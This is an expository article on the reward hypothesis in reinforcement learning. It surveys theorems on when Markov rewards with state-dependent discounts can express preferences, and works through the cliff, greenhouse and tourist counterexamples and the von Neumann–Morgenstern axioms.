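Suppose a goal is a deterministic, memoryless policy $\pi^*$ that somebody wants the agent to follow. The designer can then give a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what $\pi^*$ prescribes and −1 otherwise. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the reward hypothesis is true on this reading. The policy $\pi^*$ earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can earn more. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the total is 10, while an agent that gets the first step wrong and every later step right earns $-1 + 0.9 \cdot 10 = 8$.

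The result is trivial because the designer has to know the right behaviour in every state before writing the reward. The can-collecting robot would earn +1 for searching on a high battery and for recharging on a low one, and its reward would not depend on collecting cans. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as behaviour because all the intelligent work of working out how to reach the goal would already be done, and the agent would only have to carry out the policy.

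The trick also depends on the policy being deterministic. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A reward that makes all three moves equally good makes this policy optimal, but it also makes always playing rock optimal. The paper proves that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, makes the equal mix the only optimal policy.

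### Pitis and the fixed discount

People usually have preferences between imperfect policies as well as a view of which policy is best, and these preferences matter because an agent may never find the best one. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary MDP, with the same discount at every step, cannot represent every reasonable set of such preferences.

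The counterexample is a walk along the side of a cliff that goes on forever. There are three parallel paths, and the walker can jump down from one to the next but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, walk one step, then jump down | 70 |
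| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

Nothing here looks irrational. But suppose the utilities are values in an MDP whose three states are the three paths, and let $r_M$ and $r_H$ be the rewards for a step along the middle and high paths. Walking one step and then jumping is worth the reward for the step plus $\gamma$ times the value of jumping at once, so

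$$70 = r_M + 80\gamma, \qquad 60 = r_H + 70\gamma.$$

Subtracting gives $r_M - r_H = 10(1-\gamma)$. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so the middle path is worth exactly 10 more than the high path, whatever the discount. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30, but the walker wanted the high path to be worth 50 more. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the order reversed.

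Pitis solves this by letting the discount depend on the state and action. In the example, a step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and a step along the middle path a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. Then $25 + 0.5 \cdot 70 = 60$ and $0 + 0.875 \cdot 80 = 70$, as required, and staying forever is worth 50 on the high path and 0 on the middle one. Pitis derives this form from a slightly different version of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and three axioms about planning over time. These axioms allow a discount above 1 at some steps, provided that the distant future still counts for less and less. For example, the walker might trip on the high path half the time, slide to the middle, and then jump down, which is worth 80. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2, trying to stay high has a utility $U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \cdot 80)$, which gives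 a finite value of 182.5.

A fixed discount is enough to identify the best policy. Pitis proves that for any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any fixed discount below 1, some reward makes that policy optimal and gives it the right value. On the cliff, the best plan from either upper path is to jump down immediately. The fixed-discount MDP ranks this plan first but misranks the two worse plans of staying put. The example therefore refutes the constant discount of the standard MDP, but it only weakly challenges the reward hypothesis, which doesn't specify a discount.

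### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) were the first to test the hypothesis directly, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Alice has to turn the task into a reward, which Bob will then maximize. This setup separates the question of what a task is from whether a reward can convey it.

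The environment is a finite MDP without its reward, so Alice takes the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount and starting state as given. She may choose any deterministic Markov reward. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of histories grows so fast that learning from such rewards may be infeasible. They consider three kinds of task:

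| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | What the reward has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which deterministic policies are good enough | Give every acceptable policy a higher value than every other policy |
| Policy ordering | A ranking of deterministic policies, possibly with gaps | Give the policies values in the same order |
| Trajectory ordering | A ranking of sequences of $N$ states and actions, possibly with gaps | Give the sequences discounted totals in the same order |

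A trajectory ordering can express a preference for reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty. A set of acceptable policies has a strict version, which requires all of them to tie for the highest value, and a looser one, which lets their values differ as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

Abel and colleagues' main theorem proves that for each kind of task they consider, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward makes all four optimal, then every direction is an optimal move from every square, so zigzagging is also optimal even though it fails the task.

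Abel and Ho, two of the 2021 paper's authors, returned to its theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). They compare reward functions to expressions in a language, where the meaning of an expression is a ranking of behaviour. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. In these terms, the theorem shows that the language cannot express some meanings. Their informal restatement, that every environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward function can express, is too strong. The 2021 theorem shows only that some environments have such sets. An environment with one state has none, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set.

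### The two counterexamples

Abel and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two environments, each with two states and two actions. Bowling and colleagues later named the two types of failure "steady state" and "entailment".

In the steady-state example, Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. But Bob starts in the first state, and taking action 2 there never leads to the second. A policy that takes action 2 in both states therefore produces the same experience as the accepted policy and has the same value under every reward. This is also a small exception to the +1 and −1 trick, which makes the desired policy optimal but can't distinguish it from a policy that differs only in a state the agent never visits.

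The steady-state example is weak evidence against the reward hypothesis. Alice's preference would rest on a difference that never appears in anything that happens. Pitis had already excluded such preferences with an axiom, and it is hard to see why a theory of goals should have to include them.

The entailment example is more serious. A robot goes back and forth between two greenhouses and applies fertilizer A or B on each visit. Its choice of fertilizer doesn't affect where it goes next. The owner wants to compare the fertilizers, so the robot should use one in the first greenhouse and the other in the second, but it doesn't matter which goes where.

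Write $V(x, y)$ for the value, starting in the first greenhouse, of the policy that uses $x$ there and $y$ in the second. Let $r_1(x)$ and $r_2(y)$ be the corresponding rewards. The robot receives $r_1(x)$ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and $r_2(y)$ at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives

$$V(x, y) = \frac{r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

The value is a sum of one term for each greenhouse. Adding up the two good policies, or the two bad ones, uses each of the four rewards exactly once, and therefore

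$$V(A,B) + V(B,A) = V(A,A) + V(B,B).$$

If both good policies beat both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. This result doesn't depend on the route back to the first greenhouse. If the robot stayed in the second greenhouse after its first move, the formula's coefficients would change, but it would still be a sum of one term for each greenhouse.

The same four policies show how the two versions of the task differ. Let the reward be 1 for fertilizer A and 0 for B in both greenhouses, with $\gamma = 0.5$:

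| First greenhouse | Second greenhouse | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 |
| A | B | 4/3 |
| B | A | 2/3 |
| B | B | 0 |

If the owner only required the robot to use A in at least one greenhouse, this reward would satisfy the looser version, because the three acceptable policies all earn more than the fourth. No reward would satisfy the strict version, because the three policies can be equally good only if A and B are equally good in each greenhouse, and then using B in both is just as good.

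*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* turns this observation into a general test. A set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it can be described by listing the allowed actions in each state separately. In the greenhouse example, each state has three possible lists (A, B, or both), so nine sets pass. The four deterministic policies form 15 non-empty sets, so the strict version fails for the other six. The looser version fails for only two, "use different fertilizers" and "use the same fertilizer".

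Abel and colleagues state that Alice cannot make this kind of task expressible by any choice of transition probabilities and discount. The reason is a standard fact about MDPs, that any policy can be improved until it is optimal by changing its action in one state at a time. The two good policies differ in both states, so any such path from one to the other passes through a bad policy. If both good policies are optimal, so is every policy that combines their actions, including the bad ones.

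Alice can express the task by adding the last fertilizer used to the state and giving a reward of 1 for switching. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved the counterexample in 2022 by enriching the state in this way. Alice could instead keep the original state and use a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks what has happened and sets the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar two-state loop with a ranking of policies that reward machines can express but Markov rewards cannot. A third option is to use two rewards, one for applying A and one for applying B, and accept the policies that collect some of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can characterize any set of deterministic policies.

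The entailment example therefore refutes the version of the hypothesis in which the state is fixed in advance and the reward is a single number that depends only on the latest step. That version matters in practice because most reinforcement learning algorithms assume it.

### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also proved that, for any finite environment and any task of the three kinds, designers can use a polynomial-time algorithm to decide whether a suitable reward exists and to produce one if it does.

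The method works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight on the reward for an action in a state is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, with later times discounted. Once the algorithm has computed these weights, the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm collects these inequalities, requires each to hold by a margin of at least $\epsilon$, and uses linear programming to make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest margin is above zero, the solution is a reward function that expresses the task. Otherwise, no such function exists.

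When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares the good policies only with the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from some good policy in a single state. Comparing every good policy with every bad one would take too long, since even ten states and three actions give 59,049 deterministic policies. In that example, each good policy has at most 20 neighbours in the fringe. Checking the fringe is enough because one can improve any bad policy one state at a time until it is optimal, and the last bad policy on the way is in the fringe. If all the good policies beat that one, they also beat the bad policies that led up to it. The running time still depends on the length of Alice's list of acceptable policies, which can be enormous.

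The algorithm may need to use any real number as a reward. If Alice can only choose from a finite list of reward values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases. The algorithm can also look for one reward that works in several environments at once, but such a reward may not exist even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will work in.

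Abel and colleagues then measured how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, typically in environments with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on each set. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside specially built examples, though a random set of policies is not much like a goal a person would have.

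In a second experiment, a Q-learning agent had to cross a small grid containing a goal and a fire, and it slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire chose a safe action at right angles to the way forward and relied on a slip to make progress. With the reward the algorithm designed, the agent soon learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

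### From policies to trajectories

A year later, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh started from preferences about what happens instead of preferences about policies. In their framework, a person ranks lotteries over finite trajectories, which are sequences of steps in which the agent takes an action in one state and arrives in another. If the ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each trajectory has a utility, but the utilities need not follow any pattern, and an agent might have to remember its entire past to choose well.

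Their first additional axiom is *memorylessness*. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory that ends in some state, let $L$ and $M$ be lotteries over what happens from there, and write $\tau \cdot L$ for $\tau$ followed by $L$. The axiom requires that

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M.$$

In other words, the past must not affect how the person ranks possible futures. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that a ranking satisfies this axiom and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if every step $t$ has a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ such that

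$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\, u(\tau)$$

gives the utilities, with 0 for the empty trajectory. The multiplier is a discount that can vary from step to step and can exceed 1, much as in Pitis's result. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach it with one extra axiom, where by their count Pitis needed two and a further assumption.

With the multiplier, two preferred options can be worth less together than their two alternatives. Suppose a tourist can reach a town on foot or by bus, and then go to a concert or a film. The walk has a reward of 1 but is so tiring that it multiplies the value of the evening by 0.1. The bus ride has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The concert is worth 10 and the film 8. The tourist prefers the walk to the bus when considering the journey alone, and the concert to the film after either journey. Yet the walk and the concert are worth $1 + 0.1 \cdot 10 = 2$ together,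 while the bus and the film are worth 8.

The second axiom, *additivity*, rules this out. It applies when a lottery leads with some probability $p$ to a trajectory $\tau_1$ followed by $L$, and otherwise to something else, $N$. Another lottery leads with the same probability to $\tau_1$ followed by $M$, and otherwise to $K$. Replacing $\tau_1$ in both by any other trajectory $\tau_2$ that ends in the same state must not change which lottery the person prefers. If $X(\tau)$ and $Y(\tau)$ stand for the two lotteries with $\tau$ as the opening trajectory, the axiom requires that

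$$X(\tau_1) \succsim Y(\tau_1) \iff X(\tau_2) \succsim Y(\tau_2).$$

One consequence is that a coin toss between having both the walk and the concert and having neither must be exactly as good as a coin toss between having only the walk and having only the concert. The tourist violates this condition, because the first toss is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 1$ and the second is worth $\tfrac12 (1 + 10) = 5.5$. For any step $t$ and any later trajectory $\tau$, the condition is $r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau) = r(t) + u(\tau)$. The multiplier must therefore be 1, except where everything that can follow is worth 0 and the multiplier has no effect. The utility is then a plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that additivity, together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, is necessary and sufficient for such a sum to represent the ranking. An ordinary discount can be represented as a constant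 chance that the interaction ends after each step.

Pitis had ranked pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of trajectories alone, because a trajectory doesn't reveal the risks that an agent took. If a driver runs a red light and gets home safely, the trajectory is the same whether the junction was empty or the driver was lucky. The pairs account for the risk, but Pitis conceded that it is hard to ask people for preferences about such abstract objects. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's lotteries also include the risk, as long as the person compares whole lotteries and not single trips.

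In these terms, two policies that differ only in a state the agent never visits produce the same lottery over trajectories, so nobody can prefer one to the other, and the steady-state example from 2021 is no longer a counterexample. The other 2021 example, the greenhouse owner's ranking, violates memorylessness. The owner prefers fertilizer B in the second greenhouse after A in the first, and A after B, although the robot is standing in the same place both times. For goals of this sort, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more of the past to the state.

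## The 2023 theorem on which goals a reward can express

In a 2023 machine-learning conference paper, Bowling and colleagues define each phrase of Sutton's sentence and then work out which preferences make it true. They rank histories of observations and actions, rather than sequences of states as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had, so their result also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. Hadi reports that Abel, a coauthor, presented the argument in 2026 as seven "doors": two choices of interpretation, followed by five axioms.

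### Turning the sentence into a conjecture

In the theorem, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is defined as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. A history is a sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and the action the agent took in response. This definition doesn't depend on the environment. A person ranks histories by how desirable they are, and the environment limits which of them an agent can bring about.

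This choice excludes goals about anything a history doesn't record, such as an agent's motives. It also excludes goals that no finite history can settle, such as a robot returning to its charger infinitely often. When someone at Abel's talk asked whether researchers agree that goals are preferences, Abel said that they don't, but that preferences are general enough to be hard to reject as a starting point.

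Next, the preferences over histories have to yield preferences over policies. A policy $\pi$ running in an environment $e$ produces a lottery $D_n^\pi$ over histories of length $n$, in which each history has the probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\; \pi(a_i \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_i).$$

Bowling and colleagues count $\pi_1$ as at least as good as $\pi_2$ if there is some length $N$ such that $D_n^{\pi_1} \succsim D_n^{\pi_2}$ for every $n \ge N$. The preference may reverse any number of times before $N$.

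Under this rule, nobody can prefer one policy to another if both produce the same histories. The rule also leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose a trader gains 1 and then alternately loses 2 and gains 2, so the running total alternates between 1 and −1. A person who ranks histories by their totals can't rank this trader against one who never trades, because each is ahead at every other step. Bowling and colleagues describe their rule as one simple way of handling infinite sequences and point to alternatives, including one by Pitis. Abel and Ho likewise call it natural but "just one choice".

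The "cumulative sum" is a sum in which each step has its own reward $r(t)$ and its own discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. After $n$ steps, a policy has the value

$$V_n^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1} \gamma(t_j)\Big)\, r(t_i)\right],$$

and the reward favours the policy whose value is eventually always at least as high. With a constant discount below 1, this is the usual discounted sum. With a discount of 1 throughout, it also covers the average reward per step, because Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average must eventually have a higher total. For example, a policy that pays 1,000 to set up and then earns 1 per step overtakes a policy that earns 0.9 per step after 10,000 steps. If two policies have the same average but one of them also collects a single bonus of 5, the total favours the one with the bonus.

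This reading excludes goals that depend on the largest reward, the worst outcome or the spread of outcomes. It also excludes discount factors above 1, which Pitis had allowed. Bowling and colleagues don't address hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience fades as the delay grows.

Finally, a goal "can be well thought of" as a reward if the reward ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. Choosing the same best policy isn't enough. In Pitis's cliff example, a reward with a fixed discount ranked the best plan first but misranked two worse ones, so it would fail this test.

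The reward hypothesis now becomes the conjecture that, for every preference relation over lotteries of histories, some reward and discount rank policies in the same order as that relation does.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed their axioms in the 1940s as part of their work on game theory. Let $L$, $M$ and $N$ be any three lotteries. The notation $pL + (1-p)N$ means a lottery that leads to $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $N$. The examples are adapted from Bowling and colleagues, who use fruit and chocolate.

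- *Completeness*: $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$. A person may prefer an apple to a banana, prefer the banana, or like them equally. The person may not find them impossible to compare.
- *Transitivity*: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$. A person who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate must not prefer chocolate to the apple.
- *Independence*: for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $L \succsim M$ if and only if $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$. Suppose one coin gives an apple on heads and another gives a banana on heads, while both give chocolate on tails. If the coins have the same chance of heads, a person who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin.
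- *Continuity*: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, there is some $p$ from 0 to 1 for which $pL + (1-p)N \sim M$. If the apple is the favourite and chocolate comes last, some gamble between the two is exactly as good as a banana.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the person gets chocolate whatever they choose. If it shows heads, the choice is between an apple and a banana.

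The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem states that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ with two properties:

$$L \succsim M \iff u(L) \ge u(M), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i).$$

The first property means that better lotteries get higher numbers. The second means that the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

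When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof assigns 1 to the best and 0 to the worst, and it gives each of the others its break-even probability, which exists because of continuity. Bangkok got its 0.75 this way in the traveller's example. Without continuity, one number per outcome may not be enough. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) describe Hausner's 1954 theorem that, under the other three axioms, each lottery has a list of utilities. Of two lotteries, the preferred one has the higher utility at the first entry where their lists differ.

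### Why a reward with unlimited memory is too cheap

The four axioms are already enough to produce a reward, provided it may depend on the whole history. Suppose the agent takes step $t$ after history $h$, and let the reward be the resulting change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

When these rewards are added up, all the intermediate utilities cancel. After three steps, for example, the total is

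$$\big[u(t_1) - u(\varepsilon)\big] + \big[u(t_1 t_2) - u(t_1)\big] + \big[u(t_1 t_2 t_3) - u(t_1 t_2)\big] = u(t_1 t_2 t_3) - u(\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the empty history. A policy with a higher expected utility therefore has a higher expected total reward, with no discount at all. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, use the utility theorem in this way for histories of a fixed length: the preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some reward that depends on the history expresses them.

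Consider a visitor planning an afternoon in a city. The possible steps include a coffee ($a$), a dinner ($b$) and a trip to a museum ($t$). With the empty afternoon at 0, the visitor has these utilities:

| Afternoon | Utility |
|---|---|
| Coffee, $a$ | 1 |
| Dinner, $b$ | 3 |
| Museum, $t$ | 2 |
| Museum, then dinner, $t \cdot b$ | 3.5 |

Under the formula, the reward for dinner is 3 if it comes first, but $3.5 - 2 = 1.5$ if it comes after the museum.

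This solution is too easy because the reward merely copies the utilities. The four axioms don't connect the utility of dinner to that of a museum visit followed by dinner, so each history needs its own number. With ten possibilities at each step, there are $10^{20}$ histories of length 20. Bowling and colleagues also object that the agent can't, in general, work out such a reward from what it has just observed. It would need a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have. They therefore look for an axiom that guarantees a Markov reward.

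### Temporal γ-indifference

The new axiom comes from an observation about differences in utility. A preference relation seems to record only which of two lotteries is better, but preferences over mixtures can also record by how much. Suppose a person prefers $L$ to $M$ by $\alpha$ times as much as $N$ to $K$. In terms of utilities,

$$u(L) - u(M) = \alpha\,\big(u(N) - u(K)\big).$$

Move the negative terms to the other side and divide by $1 + \alpha$:

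$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,u(L) + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,u(K) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,u(M) + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,u(N).$$

The weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the utility of a lottery. The equation therefore means the person is indifferent between the two lotteries, and one can check this by asking the person to choose between them, without mentioning utilities.

A discount is also a statement about differences. If a step $t$ has a discount of 0.5, the difference between two futures matters half as much after $t$ as it would have mattered without it. In general, a person should prefer $t \cdot L$ to $t \cdot M$ by $\gamma(t)$ times as much as $L$ to $M$. Translating this into lotteries gives *temporal γ-indifference*, which must hold for every step $t$ and all lotteries $L$ and $M$:

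$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot L) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,M \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot M) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,L.$$

If $\gamma(t) = 1$, each side is a fair coin toss. A person who will get one of two histories at random must not care which one has the extra step $t$ in front of it, even if one history is much better than the other. If $\gamma(t) = 0$, the condition becomes $t \cdot L \sim t \cdot M$, so nothing that happens after $t$ matters. For values in between, the discount can differ from one step to another, but a given step must scale all differences between futures by the same factor.

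Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, this axiom is equivalent to additivity, one of the two axioms from 2022, when every discount is 1. It is meant to be equivalent to the other, memorylessness, when discounts can be any number from 0 upwards, but that equivalence needs a small correction. After a step with a discount of 0, a person is indifferent between all futures, whereas memorylessness as stated in 2022 requires them to keep their old ranking. In their 2025 version, Shakerinava and colleagues make an exception for "terminal" events, after which nothing matters.

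### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues' main result is that a preference relation satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$u(\varepsilon) = 0, \qquad u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

defines a utility function for it. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

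$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\,\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3),$$

which is the discounted sum in the definition of $V_n^\pi$.

The proof is short. Suppose first that the five axioms hold. The utility theorem supplies a function $u$, and since its zero is arbitrary, we can set $u(\varepsilon) = 0$. Let $r(t) = u(t)$, the utility of a history consisting only of $t$. Now apply temporal γ-indifference with any history $h$ as $L$ and the empty history as $M$. Taking utilities and multiplying by $1 + \gamma(t)$ gives

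$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The second term is zero, and what remains is the equation in the theorem.

For the other direction, suppose that such a reward and discount exist. The first four axioms hold by the utility theorem. To get the fifth, rearrange the equation as $u(t \cdot h) - \gamma(t)\,u(h) = r(t)$. The right-hand side does not depend on $h$, so the left-hand side has the same value for $h$ as for any other history $k$. Moving the negative terms across gives

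$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(k) = u(t \cdot k) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Dividing by $1 + \gamma(t)$ gives the indifference that the axiom requires. This indifference extends from single histories to lotteries because the utility of a lottery is an average.

The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor, so doubling every reward leaves the goal it expresses unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward can change the goal, because the person may be comparing histories of different lengths, and the constant is added more times in the longer one.

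The visitor's utilities show how restrictive the equation is. The museum alone is worth 2, so $r(t) = 2$. The museum followed by dinner is worth 3.5, so $3.5 = 2 + \gamma(t) \cdot 3$ and $\gamma(t) = 0.5$. Nothing is left to choose for the museum followed by coffee:

$$u(t \cdot a) = 2 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 2.5.$$

Suppose the visitor puts it at 2.2 instead. The museum then multiplies the value of dinner by 0.5 (from 3 to 1.5) but the value of coffee by 0.2 (from 1 to 0.2). A single discount can't equal both 0.5 and 0.2, and changing the unit of utility doesn't help, so no Markov reward expresses these preferences.

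The visitor has an ordinary ranking of definite plans, preferring dinner to coffee and coffee to nothing, with or without the museum. The problem appears only in gambles. Without the museum, coffee is exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of dinner, since both are worth 1. After the museum, the afternoon is worth 2.2 with coffee and $\tfrac13 \cdot 3.5 + \tfrac23 \cdot 2 = 2.5$ with the gamble, so the visitor now prefers the gamble. A person could easily have such preferences without noticing.

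The theorem as stated also excludes some preferences that fit the equation, because it limits the discount to at most 1. If the museum made the visitor hungrier, so that museum and dinner together were worth 8, $\gamma(t)$ would have to be 2.

### Finding the reward and the discount

Bowling and colleagues include an algorithm that constructs the reward and discount from a person's preferences. It considers only the empty history, each single step $t$, and each step repeated, $t \cdot t$. It sorts these by preference and searches for the break-even point of each against the best and the worst. The utility of a single step is its reward. Since $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$, the discount follows from

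$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1.$$

If the visitor valued two museum trips in a row at 3, the formula would give $3/2 - 1 = 0.5$, as before. The formula doesn't work for a step with a reward of zero, which would have to be followed by a different step. Ten possible steps require only 21 short histories, instead of $10^{20}$ long ones.

The saving is possible because the algorithm assumes the axioms hold. It never checks the rating of the museum followed by coffee, so it would return the wrong reward for the visitor who rates that sequence 2.2. The 2021 algorithm for tasks defined by policies, by contrast, reports when no suitable reward exists.

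The 2023 approach also drops the 2021 requirement that Alice know which environment Bob will work in. A reward obtained from the theorem is correct in every environment with the same observations and actions, because the person has ranked all lotteries over histories, including those that a particular environment can't produce. The drawback is that the person needs coherent preferences about many situations that will never arise.

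Many practical systems use the same discount at every step. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) adapt the fifth axiom to this case by requiring a single discount to work throughout, and call the result "Fixed Discount Indifference". This requirement is stronger, and even an ordinary game can fail it, as Bowling and colleagues note, because the discount is positive during the game and drops to zero when it ends.

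### What went wrong in the two counterexamples

Bowling and colleagues use their framework to diagnose the two counterexamples from 2021, and they find a different fault in each.

The greenhouse owner, who wants a different fertilizer in each of two greenhouses, breaks the fifth axiom. Write $A_1$ for using fertilizer A in the first greenhouse, $B_2$ for using fertilizer B in the second, and so on. The owner's preferences include

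$$A_1 \cdot B_2 \succ A_1 \cdot A_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad B_1 \cdot A_2 \succ B_1 \cdot B_2.$$

If a Markov reward expressed them, the theorem's equation would give

$$u(A_1 \cdot B_2) - u(A_1 \cdot A_2) = \gamma(A_1)\,\big(u(B_2) - u(A_2)\big).$$

The left-hand side is positive and a discount can't be negative, so $u(B_2)$ must be greater than $u(A_2)$. The same calculation for the other preference requires $u(A_2)$ to be greater than $u(B_2)$. The contradiction depends on both preferences, although Bowling and colleagues spell out only one of them. Either preference alone would fit an owner who likes one fertilizer better in the second greenhouse.

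This conflict is more severe than the visitor's. The museum changed how much better dinner was than coffee, but dinner remained better. In the greenhouses, the first step reverses the ranking of what follows, and no positive discount can do that.

The steady-state example instead fails before the axioms apply, because it violates the assumption about how preferences over policies arise. Alice prefers one policy to another even though the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches.

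If a robot could end up in a state that it isn't supposed to reach, for instance because a passer-by pushes it there, the description of the environment should give that a positive probability. The two policies then lead to different lotteries, and Alice can prefer one of them because of what the robot would do in that state. Her demand fails only if she insists that the state is impossible and that behaviour in it matters anyway.

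### The agent's goals and the designer's

Sutton's phrase "a received scalar signal" is ambiguous about where the signal comes from. Bowling and colleagues use the term *subjective goals* when the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. The agent then both holds the preferences and maximizes the reward, and they first develop the theorem for this case. They use the term *objective goals* when someone else holds the preferences and sends the reward to the agent, as with Alice and Bob.

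A designer has a separate stream of observations, which may include things the agent can't see. Suppose the can-collecting robot shuts down when its battery dies and records nothing until somebody has recharged it. The office manager sees the recharging and can make the reward depend on it. In this version of the theorem, the manager's preferences are over lotteries of the manager's own observations. If these preferences satisfy the five axioms, the theorem still holds, and there is a reward and a discount for each of the manager's observations.

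Bowling and colleagues have the designer discount each reward before sending it, so the agent only has to maximize a plain sum. For example, if every step is worth 8 and has a discount of 0.5, the agent receives 8, then 4, then 2. The designer could also send the reward and the discount separately and leave the discounting to the agent.

With objective goals, the greenhouse owner can keep a log of the last fertilizer used and base the reward on it, without changing what the robot observes. The robot then sees the same action in the same greenhouse sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and it needs its own memory to find out why. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues suggest extending the fifth axiom to observations that include the state of a finite-state machine, which would cover any goal that needs only a limited record of the past.

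This repair shows that the fifth axiom restricts goals only once somebody has fixed what an observation contains. If each log entry contained the entire history, no entry would ever occur twice. The designer could then use the change in utility as the reward for each entry, with a discount of 1, which would be equivalent to the reward with unlimited memory.

### Why the theorem neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis

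Read literally, the conjecture is false, because it covers every preference relation and no Markov reward reproduces the greenhouse owner's preferences as long as the log is missing. Sutton's hypothesis survives because its defenders have at least two replies. They can argue that preferences that violate the axioms aren't coherent goals, or that the owner has described the steps badly and should add the log.

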